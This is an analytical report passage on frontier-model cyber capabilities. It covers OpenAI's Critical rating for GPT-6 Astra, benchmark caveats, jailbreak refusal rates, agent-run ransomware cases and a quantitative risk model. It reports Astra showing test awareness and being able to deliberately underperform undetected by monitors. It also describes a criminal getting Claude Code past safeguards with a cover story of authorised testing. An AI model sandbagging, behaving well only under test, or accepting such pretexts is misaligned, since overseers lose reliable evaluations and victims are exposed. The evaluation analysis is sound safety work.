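The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches a level in the table if it meets either condition listed.

| Level | Conditions | What OpenAI must do |
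|---|---|---|
| High | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Put strong safeguards in place before release |
| Critical | Finds unknown flaws and develops exploits of "all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

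A *hardened* system is one whose owners have strengthened it against attack. The framework does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a hardened one must be. High is meant to cover a large increase in familiar kinds of attack, and Critical a new kind of threat. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which then decides. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

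OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. High may be more relevant to ransomware than Critical, because gangs can choose badly protected victims. A Critical model would also put well-protected organisations at risk, and one zero-day in widely used software could let a gang into many of them at once.

### From the August notice to the September rating

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for a final rating, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also restricted the model's network access, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring every use of it as an agent,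 including in training.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, including part of Astra's own, after the Hugging Face break-in. Some larger runs for future versions of Astra stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

It is debatable whether this satisfied the rule about halting development. OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it says it put new safety requirements in place before restarting the large run. Setting those requirements may be what the framework meant by specifying safeguards. However, *Path to Astra* lists the measures taken for one model, not a general Critical standard, so outsiders have little to check them against. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August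 that the company was rewriting the framework. Changing the rules just as a model reaches them looks bad, but OpenAI had to add something because the 2025 version had left the Critical standard unwritten.

### OpenAI's benchmark scores

The scores below come mainly from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer report on the model's abilities and safeguards.

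| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in a browser engine | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt | Exploit 20 recent flaws in the same engine | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working attacks | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browser engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
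| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence for a Critical rating. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The agent receives a description of each flaw and the change that fixed it, so it does not have to find the flaws itself. The test divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code, and a program checks each one. In May 2026, Mythos Preview was able to run its own code using 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so with one flaw, and only in OpenAI's own scaffold.

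Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different known flaw and broke in through that instead. OpenAI acknowledged that such knowledge may have inflated the result. The scoring is also generous, because an agent gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds. An agent with a 60% chance on every attempt would get a perfect score on the whole benchmark about two times in three. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. A high score was also not enough for a Critical rating. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, High even though it scored 81.7%.

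To reduce the effect of memorization, OpenAI rebuilt the test with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% according to the launch announcement, but 31.5% according to an appendix added to the system card on 22 September, with no explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, which is too low because a limit on the number of turns cut its attempts short. It scored 11.5% with fewer limits, so Astra's lead is probably closer to threefold than sevenfold.

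The drop from 100% to 39% does not show how much Astra had memorised, because the rebuilt test appears to report an average success rate instead of the best of five attempts, and some of the vulnerabilities it includes may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks. This result was unplanned, but it was the most relevant one for the Critical rating.

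Substituting a different flaw, as seen in ExploitBench, is less of a problem in ExploitGym because an AI judge rejects attacks that do this. OpenAI ran an updated version that keeps the agent offline, a sensible change after the July break-in. Astra solved 42.4% of the tasks, or about 368, roughly 100 more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The best Anthropic model in OpenAI's comparison scored 30.4%, about the same as Sol. But the flaws in ExploitGym are also known in advance, and the agent receives an input that triggers each one, so the test provides better evidence of an agent's ability to exploit flaws than to find them.

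### A real browser and operating system

The strongest evidence OpenAI published came from longer tests on widely used software. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had to find the flaws itself, so it could not succeed just by remembering a published attack.

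In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to combine several previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's *sandbox*, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public release's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control of a hardened system in less than 12 hours.

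The experts gave no technical help, but they noticed that the first browser was too easy and sent Astra back to work, which is a small departure from "without human intervention". A more serious limitation is that outside experts cannot judge how hard the targets were, because OpenAI describes only two in detail and withholds their names. OpenAI has a good reason for this secrecy, since the flaws may still be unpatched.

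### Irregular's three suites

OpenAI also gave Irregular access to Astra before release. The firm's broadest test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real software and devices. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

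The difficulty labels are predictions, because nobody plants a flaw in these systems. Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty from features such as the system's complexity, its defences and how closely people have already examined it. These estimates look unreliable, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. The Elite result of none out of seven is also weak evidence of a firm limit, since by the exact method used earlier it is compatible with a true success rate of up to 41%.

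Some challenges can be solved with known flaws, so the 86 successes don't all represent new discoveries. But Astra did find several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. It also broke into a common browser's engine, though Irregular had switched off the sandbox for that challenge. An attacker would need another flaw to get past the sandbox and take over an ordinary computer.

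CyScenarioBench measures longer operations. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Irregular builds the scenarios from real incidents, as its paper *CyScenarioBench* describes. Its researchers study what the attackers decided at each point and what limited them, then draw an *attack tree*, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step.

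Suppose criminals reached a company's payroll records by persuading the help desk to reset a password. Those records would be the goal at the top of the tree. One branch might go through the help desk and require an employee's name, while another might go through an outdated server and require access to the internal network. Irregular would then build a new fictional company, with different machines and layout, where an attacker faces similar choices. An agent that remembered the original incident would still have to work out which route worked.

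The environments can include security monitoring that responds to the attack and simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive. Some scenarios hide passwords in meeting recordings. These features cover parts of an attack that the ranges described earlier leave out. The suite is especially relevant to ransomware because gangs often get in by deceiving staff.

Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so outsiders cannot check whether they resemble the incidents they are based on, whether the simulated employees are too gullible, or how many of the ten include a responsive defender. They also cannot look for shortcuts or time human experts on the same tasks. Most of these problems don't undermine the comparison between Astra and Sol, because both models were tested on the same suite. The 59% is much harder to interpret because outsiders don't know how difficult the scenarios are. Irregular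 could let an independent group inspect a few of them without publishing any.

The third suite, Atomic Challenges, contains 22 narrow tasks, of which Astra solved 20 at least once. The evasion scores mentioned earlier, 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol, come from this suite.

### Hardened and fully hardened

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. OpenAI concluded that Astra met a threshold that requires successful attacks on many hardened systems. Both findings can be true because those systems need not include the best protected ones, so a model could meet the threshold and still fail every Elite challenge.

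The targets and conditions also differed. OpenAI's experts chose a browser and an operating system, supplied the source code and allowed more than a day of work with dozens of helper agents. Irregular tested a much wider range of systems without access to the public internet. Astra might have solved some of the remaining FrontierCyber challenges under OpenAI's conditions. Irregular does not define "fully hardened" in its article, so it is unclear whether the browser OpenAI used would have qualified.

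The condition about zero-days is still demanding if read literally, because it requires exploits of all severity levels in many critical systems. OpenAI's plain-language explanation of the rating mentions "many well-protected systems" and a model working without a person "guiding each step". It leaves out the severity levels and does not require the systems to be critical. The two detailed expert tests, Irregular's zero-days and the successes on Sandbox Bench together make a good case that the model meets this looser version, but they do not clearly establish that it meets the literal condition.

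In September, less evidence supported the alternative condition, which concerns novel attacks carried out from start to finish. CyScenarioBench tests whole operations, but its scenarios are based on past attacks, so a model may succeed without devising a new strategy. AISI's later results on Zero Energy are better evidence for this condition, although that network had no security team.

Rating Astra Critical was still sensible. Too high a rating would mean some delay and inconvenience for customers, while too low a rating could have led OpenAI to release a dangerous tool with weaker protection. However, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran much of the testing and then judged its own safeguards sufficient for release.

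The outside evidence is not fully independent either. Irregular says it worked with OpenAI and praises the company's commitment to testing, but does not disclose who paid for the evaluation. ExploitGym has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Wang and colleagues say that the academic authors designed the benchmark and methods, while the companies gave feedback, provided model access and helped run some experiments. AISI is a government body, so it does not depend on developers for funding, but it needs their cooperation to test models before release. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and Irregular's conclusion was more cautious than OpenAI's.

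### Safeguards and vetted access

OpenAI responded to the Critical rating by tightening controls on what users could do with Astra rather than withholding it from the public. It released the model first to a limited group of organisations and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days.

The most widely quoted improvement is in refusals. On a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's refusal training, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra failed about a fifth as often. The comparison favours Astra somewhat, because the prompts came from systems instructed to defeat earlier models. On ordinary chats about cybersecurity, Astra's average safety score was slightly lower than Sol's (0.970 against 0.983), so its gain was mainly in resisting deliberate manipulation.

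A failure rate of 8.5% would still be too high if refusals were the only protection, because someone who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds filters that can stop an answer while the model is writing it, and restricts or bans suspicious accounts. Four private firms tested the combined safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it has addressed them. AISI succeeded against earlier safeguards, which is a reason to expect that people will find more jailbreaks.

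Security professionals need some of the help that these controls block, so OpenAI offers vetted organisations and individuals a less restricted version of Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Compared with ordinary access, Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for requests to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for authorised attack exercises. The programme still blocks most requests outside its scope, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

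This arrangement lets defenders test their own systems, but it also makes a vetted account valuable to criminals. OpenAI requires individual members to use stronger account security and includes stolen accounts in its threat model. It introduced the programme gradually, starting with a small group of testers. Tiered access seems better than a complete ban on exploit writing, provided OpenAI can spot compromised accounts quickly.

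Other measures guard against Astra attacking something on its own initiative. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting systems that the agent was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted them in 56% of tests and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but the system card also reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.6% for Sol. Some of Astra's good behaviour may therefore be limited to tests.

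OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without the company's monitors noticing. This probably did not affect Astra's Critical rating, since underperforming would have made the model look less dangerous. It would matter more for a later model that scored just below a threshold.

### Other developers' thresholds

Other companies define their thresholds differently, so OpenAI's Critical rating has no exact equivalent elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* places its cyber threshold under misuse and deals with misaligned models separately, while OpenAI's cyber category covers both. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and says it applies some protections before a model reaches one. In April 2026 it added another type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in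 some areas of risk.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework based its cyber threshold on uplift, meaning whether a model would help attackers enough to add harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's 2025 policies set no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, although the company restricted Mythos Preview in 2026. The tests of Astra measured what the model could do by itself, with no comparison group of attackers working without it, so they would not have been enough to decide whether it crossed a threshold based on uplift.

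## Ransomware attacks run partly by agents: JadePuffer and 3AM

Criminals already use agents in extortion attacks. Investigators have described three cases in some detail: a 2025 data theft campaign, the JadePuffer attack of June 2026, and an attack on a group of British schools in September 2026. In each case, a person directed the operation and an agent appears to have done much of the technical work. These cases are a useful check on the tests because the victims were real and the attackers needed someone to pay.

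### The Claude Code campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to release it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal did not encrypt the victims' files, so this was extortion but not strictly ransomware.

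The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, with preferred methods, priorities for choosing targets, and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses. During the break-ins, it searched networks, extracted credentials and advised on how to spread. It also disguised the criminal's tools to get them past security software. After the data was stolen, it sorted the records, calculated ransom demands based on the victims' finances, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to about $500,000, with deadlines of two or three days. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

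It is less clear how independently the model worked. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In places, the written account describes a smaller role in the break-ins, limited to support and guidance during a live operation. Anthropic was well placed to judge because it runs the service the criminal used, but outsiders cannot check its judgement because the examples it published are simulated.

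A low solve rate for an unaided agent is poor evidence that criminals would find it useless. Test scores from the period gave little reason to expect much success in real attacks. Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model of the same year, succeeded on only three of the 40 MHBench networks without Incalmo. But an agent on a range has no help and only one network to attack, whereas a criminal can suggest a method, correct the agent's mistakes and abandon a difficult victim for an easier one.

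### JadePuffer and the evidence for autonomy

In July 2026 the cloud security firm Sysdig announced what it considered the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. Klein had said nearly the same of the 2025 campaign, so Sysdig's claim of a first depends on counting only attacks that encrypt data. Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to whoever was behind the attack, but many reports used it for the agent.

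*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent got in through a server running Langflow, open-source software for building AI applications. The flaw it used had been public for more than a year. The agent searched the server for passwords and keys, explored neighbouring services and left itself a way to return. It then attacked the intended target, a separate database server with weaknesses that were several years old. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases.

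The agent's code was full of comments explaining its choices, such as which databases were most valuable. People seldom annotate a command they will use only once, but language models routinely do. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but they don't show that an agent ran it, because a person could have asked a chatbot for the code and run it by hand.

The speed of the corrections is better evidence. At one point the agent created an administrator account but could not log in. Within 31 seconds it had sent a new program that dealt with the likely cause, deleted the faulty account and created another. The login worked 11 seconds later. Other corrections were just as specific to the error, so the agent was doing more than repeating failed commands. A person passing messages between a chatbot and the server might manage one such exchange in half a minute, but is much less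 likely to have done so for the more than 600 separate pieces of code that Sysdig counted in a short period.

Sysdig also reported that the agent read ordinary text on the target and acted on its meaning, in sessions weeks apart. This rules out a simple scanning program but not a human intruder. Clark describes the text as "planted", which suggests that the researchers had set up the entry server as a decoy, though he does not say so. If they had, the first break-in was probably no harder than entering a range with a planted route.

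Sysdig's remaining evidence is the payment address in the ransom note, which is a well-known example from Bitcoin's documentation. A model could easily have reproduced it from training data. However, the address belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may have supplied it. Sysdig acknowledged that it could not tell which explanation was right, so the address is weak evidence of autonomy.

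A model was probably choosing and running the commands, given how many there were and how quickly they ran. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, so it could not tell how much the operator had told the agent to do.

### What the agent did not do

Clark told CyberScoop in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent logged in to the target database with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it obtain. CyberScoop inferred that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in, while Sysdig's own report leaves its origin open. "End to end" therefore covers the work from the agent's first break-in to the ransom note, except possibly obtaining that password.

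The agent also mishandled the encryption key, which ransomware operators need to restore data for victims who pay. It generated a random key, displayed it once, and neither saved it nor sent it anywhere. Clark concluded that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. An agent normally reads whatever its programs display, so a copy of the key may survive in the operator's logs, which Sysdig could not examine. In its comments, the agent also claimed to have copied the databases elsewhere before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

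The lost key matters because many victims pay to recover their data. In a survey covered by SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026*, 48% of victims had done so, and the median payment was $769,000. A criminal without the key can't restore the data, and a cautious victim who asks for one decrypted file as proof will discover this before paying. Without a stolen copy, the criminal can't carry out a threat to publish the data either. If the model invented the payment address, any ransom paid would have gone to a stranger.

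If the attacker loses the key, the victim is worse off than after a competent attack, because paying no longer brings the data back. An unknown attacker might lose only a single payment as a result, but victims of a gang that repeatedly lost keys would learn not to pay.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, saw the lost key as a sign that an amateur had let the model run without checking its work. He also worried that people were forgetting the human operator, as Scholes (2026) reported in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*. His reading is plausible but only partly reassuring, because it would mean that someone who could not run a ransomware business could still destroy a company's production database.

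### A repaired attack within weeks

Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* on 20 July that the same operator soon returned to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built encryption program. It protects each key so that the attacker can recover it later, correcting the earlier mistake. The program targets about 180 file types, including trained AI models. Sysdig estimated that rebuilding one such model would cost a company $75,000 to $500,000.

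When the agent could not download the program normally, it wrote and revised a series of scripts to get the program past an isolation barrier. It had a working version in under five and a half minutes. Sysdig again saw no data theft, so encryption was the attacker's only leverage.

Sysdig did not say whether a person or a model had written the encryption program. Either way, the agent could now use a fixed tool instead of improvising the encryption during the attack, much as models did with Incalmo. The smaller model in the NYU prototype also had trouble with broken encryption, but JadePuffer's quick repair suggests that defenders can't rely on such mistakes for long.

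### The 3AM attack on schools

The school attack seems to have involved more human direction. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by the security firm Bitdefender in November 2026, Baciu attributes the attack to an affiliate of 3AM, a ransomware service. Coker (2026) reports in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* that the service's encryption program first appeared in February 2023.

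Bitdefender could not establish how the attacker got in. In the first recorded activity, on 10 September, the attacker stole passwords from the schools' backup system. Over the next few days the attacker tested ways to control other machines, created two administrator accounts and stole 40 financial files. On 19 September the attacker linked the schools' separate account systems so that a login from one would work in another. This took about three hours and let the attacker reach 50 machines. The attacker then tried to remove the security software and encrypted 37 of the machines.

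The investigators used the time between commands to distinguish those written by a person from those written by the model. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, changed one part of it 49 seconds after that, and replaced it with a completely different command after another 47 seconds. Across nine retries, the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds however much the command changed. A person writing commands by hand would normally take longer to rewrite one completely than to make a small correction.

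Before the retries began, the commands were simpler and came two to 16 minutes apart. The attacker also took minutes to move on to each new task. Bitdefender inferred that a person was reading the results and choosing each task, while a model rewrote failed commands until they worked. Some commands also contained errors typical of a model, such as a request to the backup software that did not match the manufacturer's manual.

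| Part of the attack | Who or what probably did it |
|---|---|
| Setting goals and choosing the next task | A person |
| Rewriting commands that failed | A model |
| Linking the account systems | A model handling repetitive work under human direction |
| Encrypting the machines | The 3AM service's existing program |

The evidence for this division is weaker than the evidence for JadePuffer. Nine retries are a small sample, and an experienced affiliate with a file of ready-made commands could have pasted in a different one within 47 seconds. The steady delays would also fit a person copying text between a chatbot and the victim's machine. Baciu acknowledges this possibility, since Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's own computer. He also presents the model's role in linking the account systems only as an interpretation.

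Bitdefender thought the attack required no skill or money that the attackers lacked, so the model probably saved labour more than it added ability. Attacks could still become more frequent, because an affiliate who spends less time on failed commands can take on more victims. Bitdefender expects such mixed attacks to become more common in 2027. The affiliate also used an established encryption program, which avoided the kind of mistake that left JadePuffer's first operation with nothing to sell.

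### How reliably traces show autonomy

Bitdefender sorts attacks involving AI into three types. In an *AI-generated* attack, a model writes the malware. In an *AI-assisted* attack, people build the tools and use AI to work faster. In an *AI-operated* attack, a model chooses the commands during the intrusion and reacts to the results. Code comments and errors typical of models can appear in all three types, so only behaviour during the intrusion, such as timing and the response to unexpected errors, helps show whether a model was operating the attack.

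Conventional automation can also look like an agent. ZeroFox's *AI Ransomware Toolkit* (2026) describes a criminal toolkit that includes a program for exploring company networks. The program looked AI-driven but was reportedly not a language model reasoning on its own.

Even a fairly good clue can mislead if agent-run attacks are rare. As an invented example, suppose agents run 5% of intrusions, and a clue appears in 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 intrusions, the clue would appear in 45 run by agents and 95 run by people, so only about a third of the flagged cases would involve an agent. The problem will grow for clues in the code itself, because more and more human attackers use chatbots to write their commands.

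Researchers could measure the real error rates by recording attacks on a test range under known conditions. Some attackers would work by hand, some would paste commands from a chatbot, and some would leave the work to an agent. Investigators would then try to tell the groups apart using only the victim's logs. The penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues already compared people with and without an agent on the same network, so its logs might be a good place to start.

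Sysdig and Bitdefender sell security products, and claiming to have found the first attack of its kind brings them attention. Anthropic's report makes the company look vigilant, but in it Anthropic also admits that criminals got past its safeguards. These interests don't make the companies' observations false. The recorded times and commands are more trustworthy than the label "first", especially where a firm states what it could not establish, as both Sysdig and Bitdefender did.

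### Real attacks and test conditions

| Condition | Typical test | The real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Testers name it | A person chose JadePuffer's victim; in 2025 the criminal set priorities and the model scanned for openings |
| Starting access | Often a foothold or password | JadePuffer's database password had an unknown origin; the way into the schools is unknown |
| Weaknesses | Usually planted | Old, published flaws for JadePuffer; stolen passwords and ordinary Windows tools in the schools |
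| Human help | None during the attempt | Standing instructions in 2025; probably the choice of each task in the schools |
| Defenders | Usually none | Security software at the schools, which the attacker tried to remove |
| Success | A flag or control of a machine | A payment, which none of the investigators reported |

JadePuffer's targets look more like the weakly defended network of The Last Ones than the hardened one of Zero Energy, which supports AISI's concern about small, vulnerable systems. None of the three cases shows the kind of original research that the Astra models did on Zero Energy. But all three cases predate GPT-6.2 Astra's release, and an attacker who can succeed with familiar methods has little reason to try anything harder.

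The last row of the table shows where a test could be most misleading. A range that checked only whether the agent had encrypted the database would have counted JadePuffer's first attack as a success. ZeroFox, a threat intelligence firm, thought at the time that agents wrote unreliable code and were likely to produce extortion demands that did not work. It had seen no ready-made agent kits for sale, and predicted that the next known case would come from an obscure or little-respected group. The 3AM attack fits that forecast poorly, because the affiliate worked with a service more than three years old.

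Real cases also can't be used to calculate a solve rate. Testers record failed attempts, but a company is unlikely to investigate an agent that gives up at its login page. The known victims of the 2025 campaign were among thousands of systems scanned, and nobody has published how many attempted break-ins failed.

### How common such attacks are

The most widely reported figure is misleading. The 84% in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* comes from a 2026 survey commissioned by Semperis, which sells security and recovery products. It is a share of respondents, not of attacks, and adds the 40% who reported AI-based attacks to the 44% who reported attacks on their own AI systems, as THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) explains.

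The survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that ransomware had disrupted. Even the 40% figure is weak evidence about agents, because an "AI-based" attack could be one in which a model only wrote the phishing email. In another survey, two-thirds of ransomware victims thought AI had made the attack more effective (Palmer, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*). But victims are poorly placed to judge this. Even Bitdefender, which had detailed records of the school attack, could not tell whether a person was pasting in the commands.

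Total attack numbers do not settle the question either. THE Journal's *Global Ransomware Attacks Rise 23% in Q3* (2026) reports that the security firm NCC Group counted 23% more ransomware activity in the third quarter of 2026. Agents may have contributed to the increase, but so may the growing number of gangs. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) says that the response firm S-RM dealt with 67 groups in 2025, up from 58 the year before.

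Sophos, another security firm, surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations that had suffered ransomware attacks. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 18% of cases and through malicious email or phishing in half. An agent that enters as JadePuffer did is therefore using one of the less common routes. But an agent can also take over after a person has tricked an employee or bought a password, and statistics on entry would not show the agent's involvement.

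None of these figures counts attacks that agents ran. Few cases are documented, and in early July Sysdig had not seen JadePuffer attack anyone else. The true number could be much higher, because an agent that leaves no comments and uses ordinary administrative tools may look like any other intruder. Firms such as S-RM, which handled more than 800 incidents in 2025, could produce a better estimate by recording whether a model appeared to choose the commands in each incident, and marking those where they could not tell.

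## A model that turns test scores into ransomware risk

Nobody has counted the attacks that agents run, so the harm AI adds has to be estimated from its parts. A team led by the research organisation SaferAI published such an estimate in December 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The team built nine risk models that convert scores on two hacking benchmarks into an expected yearly loss in dollars. It advised against using the exact figures for decisions, and they are very uncertain. The calculation is still useful because people have to write down their guesses to do it, which lets others find the ones that matter most.

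### The formula

Each risk model multiplies four inputs:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack

The attackers in the nine scenarios range from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to spies working for a leading state. Two scenarios involve ransomware attacks, one on small and medium firms and the other on large firms.

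The team broke down the probability of success by ATT&CK tactic, using the older list of 14. It included a tactic only if failure there would make the whole attack fail. It left out Defense Evasion, for example, because an attacker who gets caught already counts as failing at some other step. An attack succeeds only if every included step succeeds, so the model multiplies the probabilities.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasons for this approach. AI developers' safety frameworks, including the one behind GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating, set thresholds for what a model can do, while the public cares about the resulting harm. Aviation regulators set a numerical limit on catastrophic failures, and a similar limit for AI would need a risk estimate in comparable units. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026)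 also proposes using networks of linked probabilities to set such limits.

### A ransomware gang without AI

The worked example concerns groups of about ten people with about $1 million, who act as affiliates and practise double extortion. They attack firms with 75 to 250 employees and get in through known flaws in internet-facing systems. In the baseline, AI gives them no useful help.

To estimate the number of groups, the team started with 700 ransomware affiliates and assumed that about 200 were groups of this size. It then assumed that 40% of those groups attacked smaller firms, that 40% of those used double extortion, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, and the team estimated that each made 200 attempts a year.

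| Step | Baseline probability of success |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% |
| Resource Development | 100% |
| Initial Access | 60% |
| Execution | 50% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% |
| Discovery | 85% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% |
| Collection | 90% |
| Command and Control | 90% |
| Exfiltration | 85% |
| Impact | 80% |

Multiplied together, these give 6.4%, or about one success in 16 attempts.

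The team estimated that recovery costs a victim $650,000. It put the average ransom payment at $550,000 and assumed that 30% of victims pay, which adds an average of $165,000 per successful attack. The total harm per successful attack is then $815,000.

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

The team rounded the harm to $0.8 million and reported $102 million.

As a check, the paper calculated what the gangs would earn. Each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. If all affiliates earned at that rate, they would collect about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that Chainalysis first estimated for 2024. This makes the ransom figures plausible, but it doesn't test the recovery costs, which account for four-fifths of the modelled harm.

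### From benchmark scores to estimates

There is no data on how a gang's success changes with the benchmark score of the AI it uses, so the team asked experts. The question for each input was, roughly, what value it would take if a certain task were the hardest one an AI could reliably solve. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried this on a single step of an attack.

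The team used a *Delphi study*, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached took part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, covering five tasks for each of ten inputs, so the team ran the human study only for this scenario.

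The tasks came from the CTF collection Cybench and from BountyBench, which contains real flaws that researchers had reported for a reward. The team used BountyBench for the number of groups, the number of attempts and the early steps. It used Cybench for lateral movement, the final impact, the extortion and the harm. Some of these pairings are weak. Cybench's cryptography puzzles have little to do with how much a company will pay, and the team conceded that ransom size might not depend on either benchmark.

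The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. Some expected newcomers to start attacking with old ransomware code. Others thought the main barriers were commercial, since LockBit had asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin and victims are less likely to take an unknown gang seriously. The experts also disagreed about how often groups would attempt attacks. AI could speed up the technical work that takes most of a group's time, but a group that attacks more often risks attracting the police.

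For all nine scenarios, the team also used *simulated experts*. It asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a defender, and had one human expert review the answers. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies its inputs, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

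Both groups gave some inconsistent estimates. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though it could also solve all the easier ones. One human expert apparently ignored the baseline value and gave an estimate only a third as large.

### Changing one input at a time

In the next table, one input changes while the others stay at their baseline values. The table uses the simulated experts' most likely values for the best AI available in October 2025 and for an AI that reliably solves everything in both benchmarks. Six of the 11 steps already had baseline probabilities of 85% or more, and the team did not ask about them, so they stay at baseline.

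| Input changed | Baseline | 2025 AI | Yearly harm | AI that solves both benchmarks | Yearly harm |
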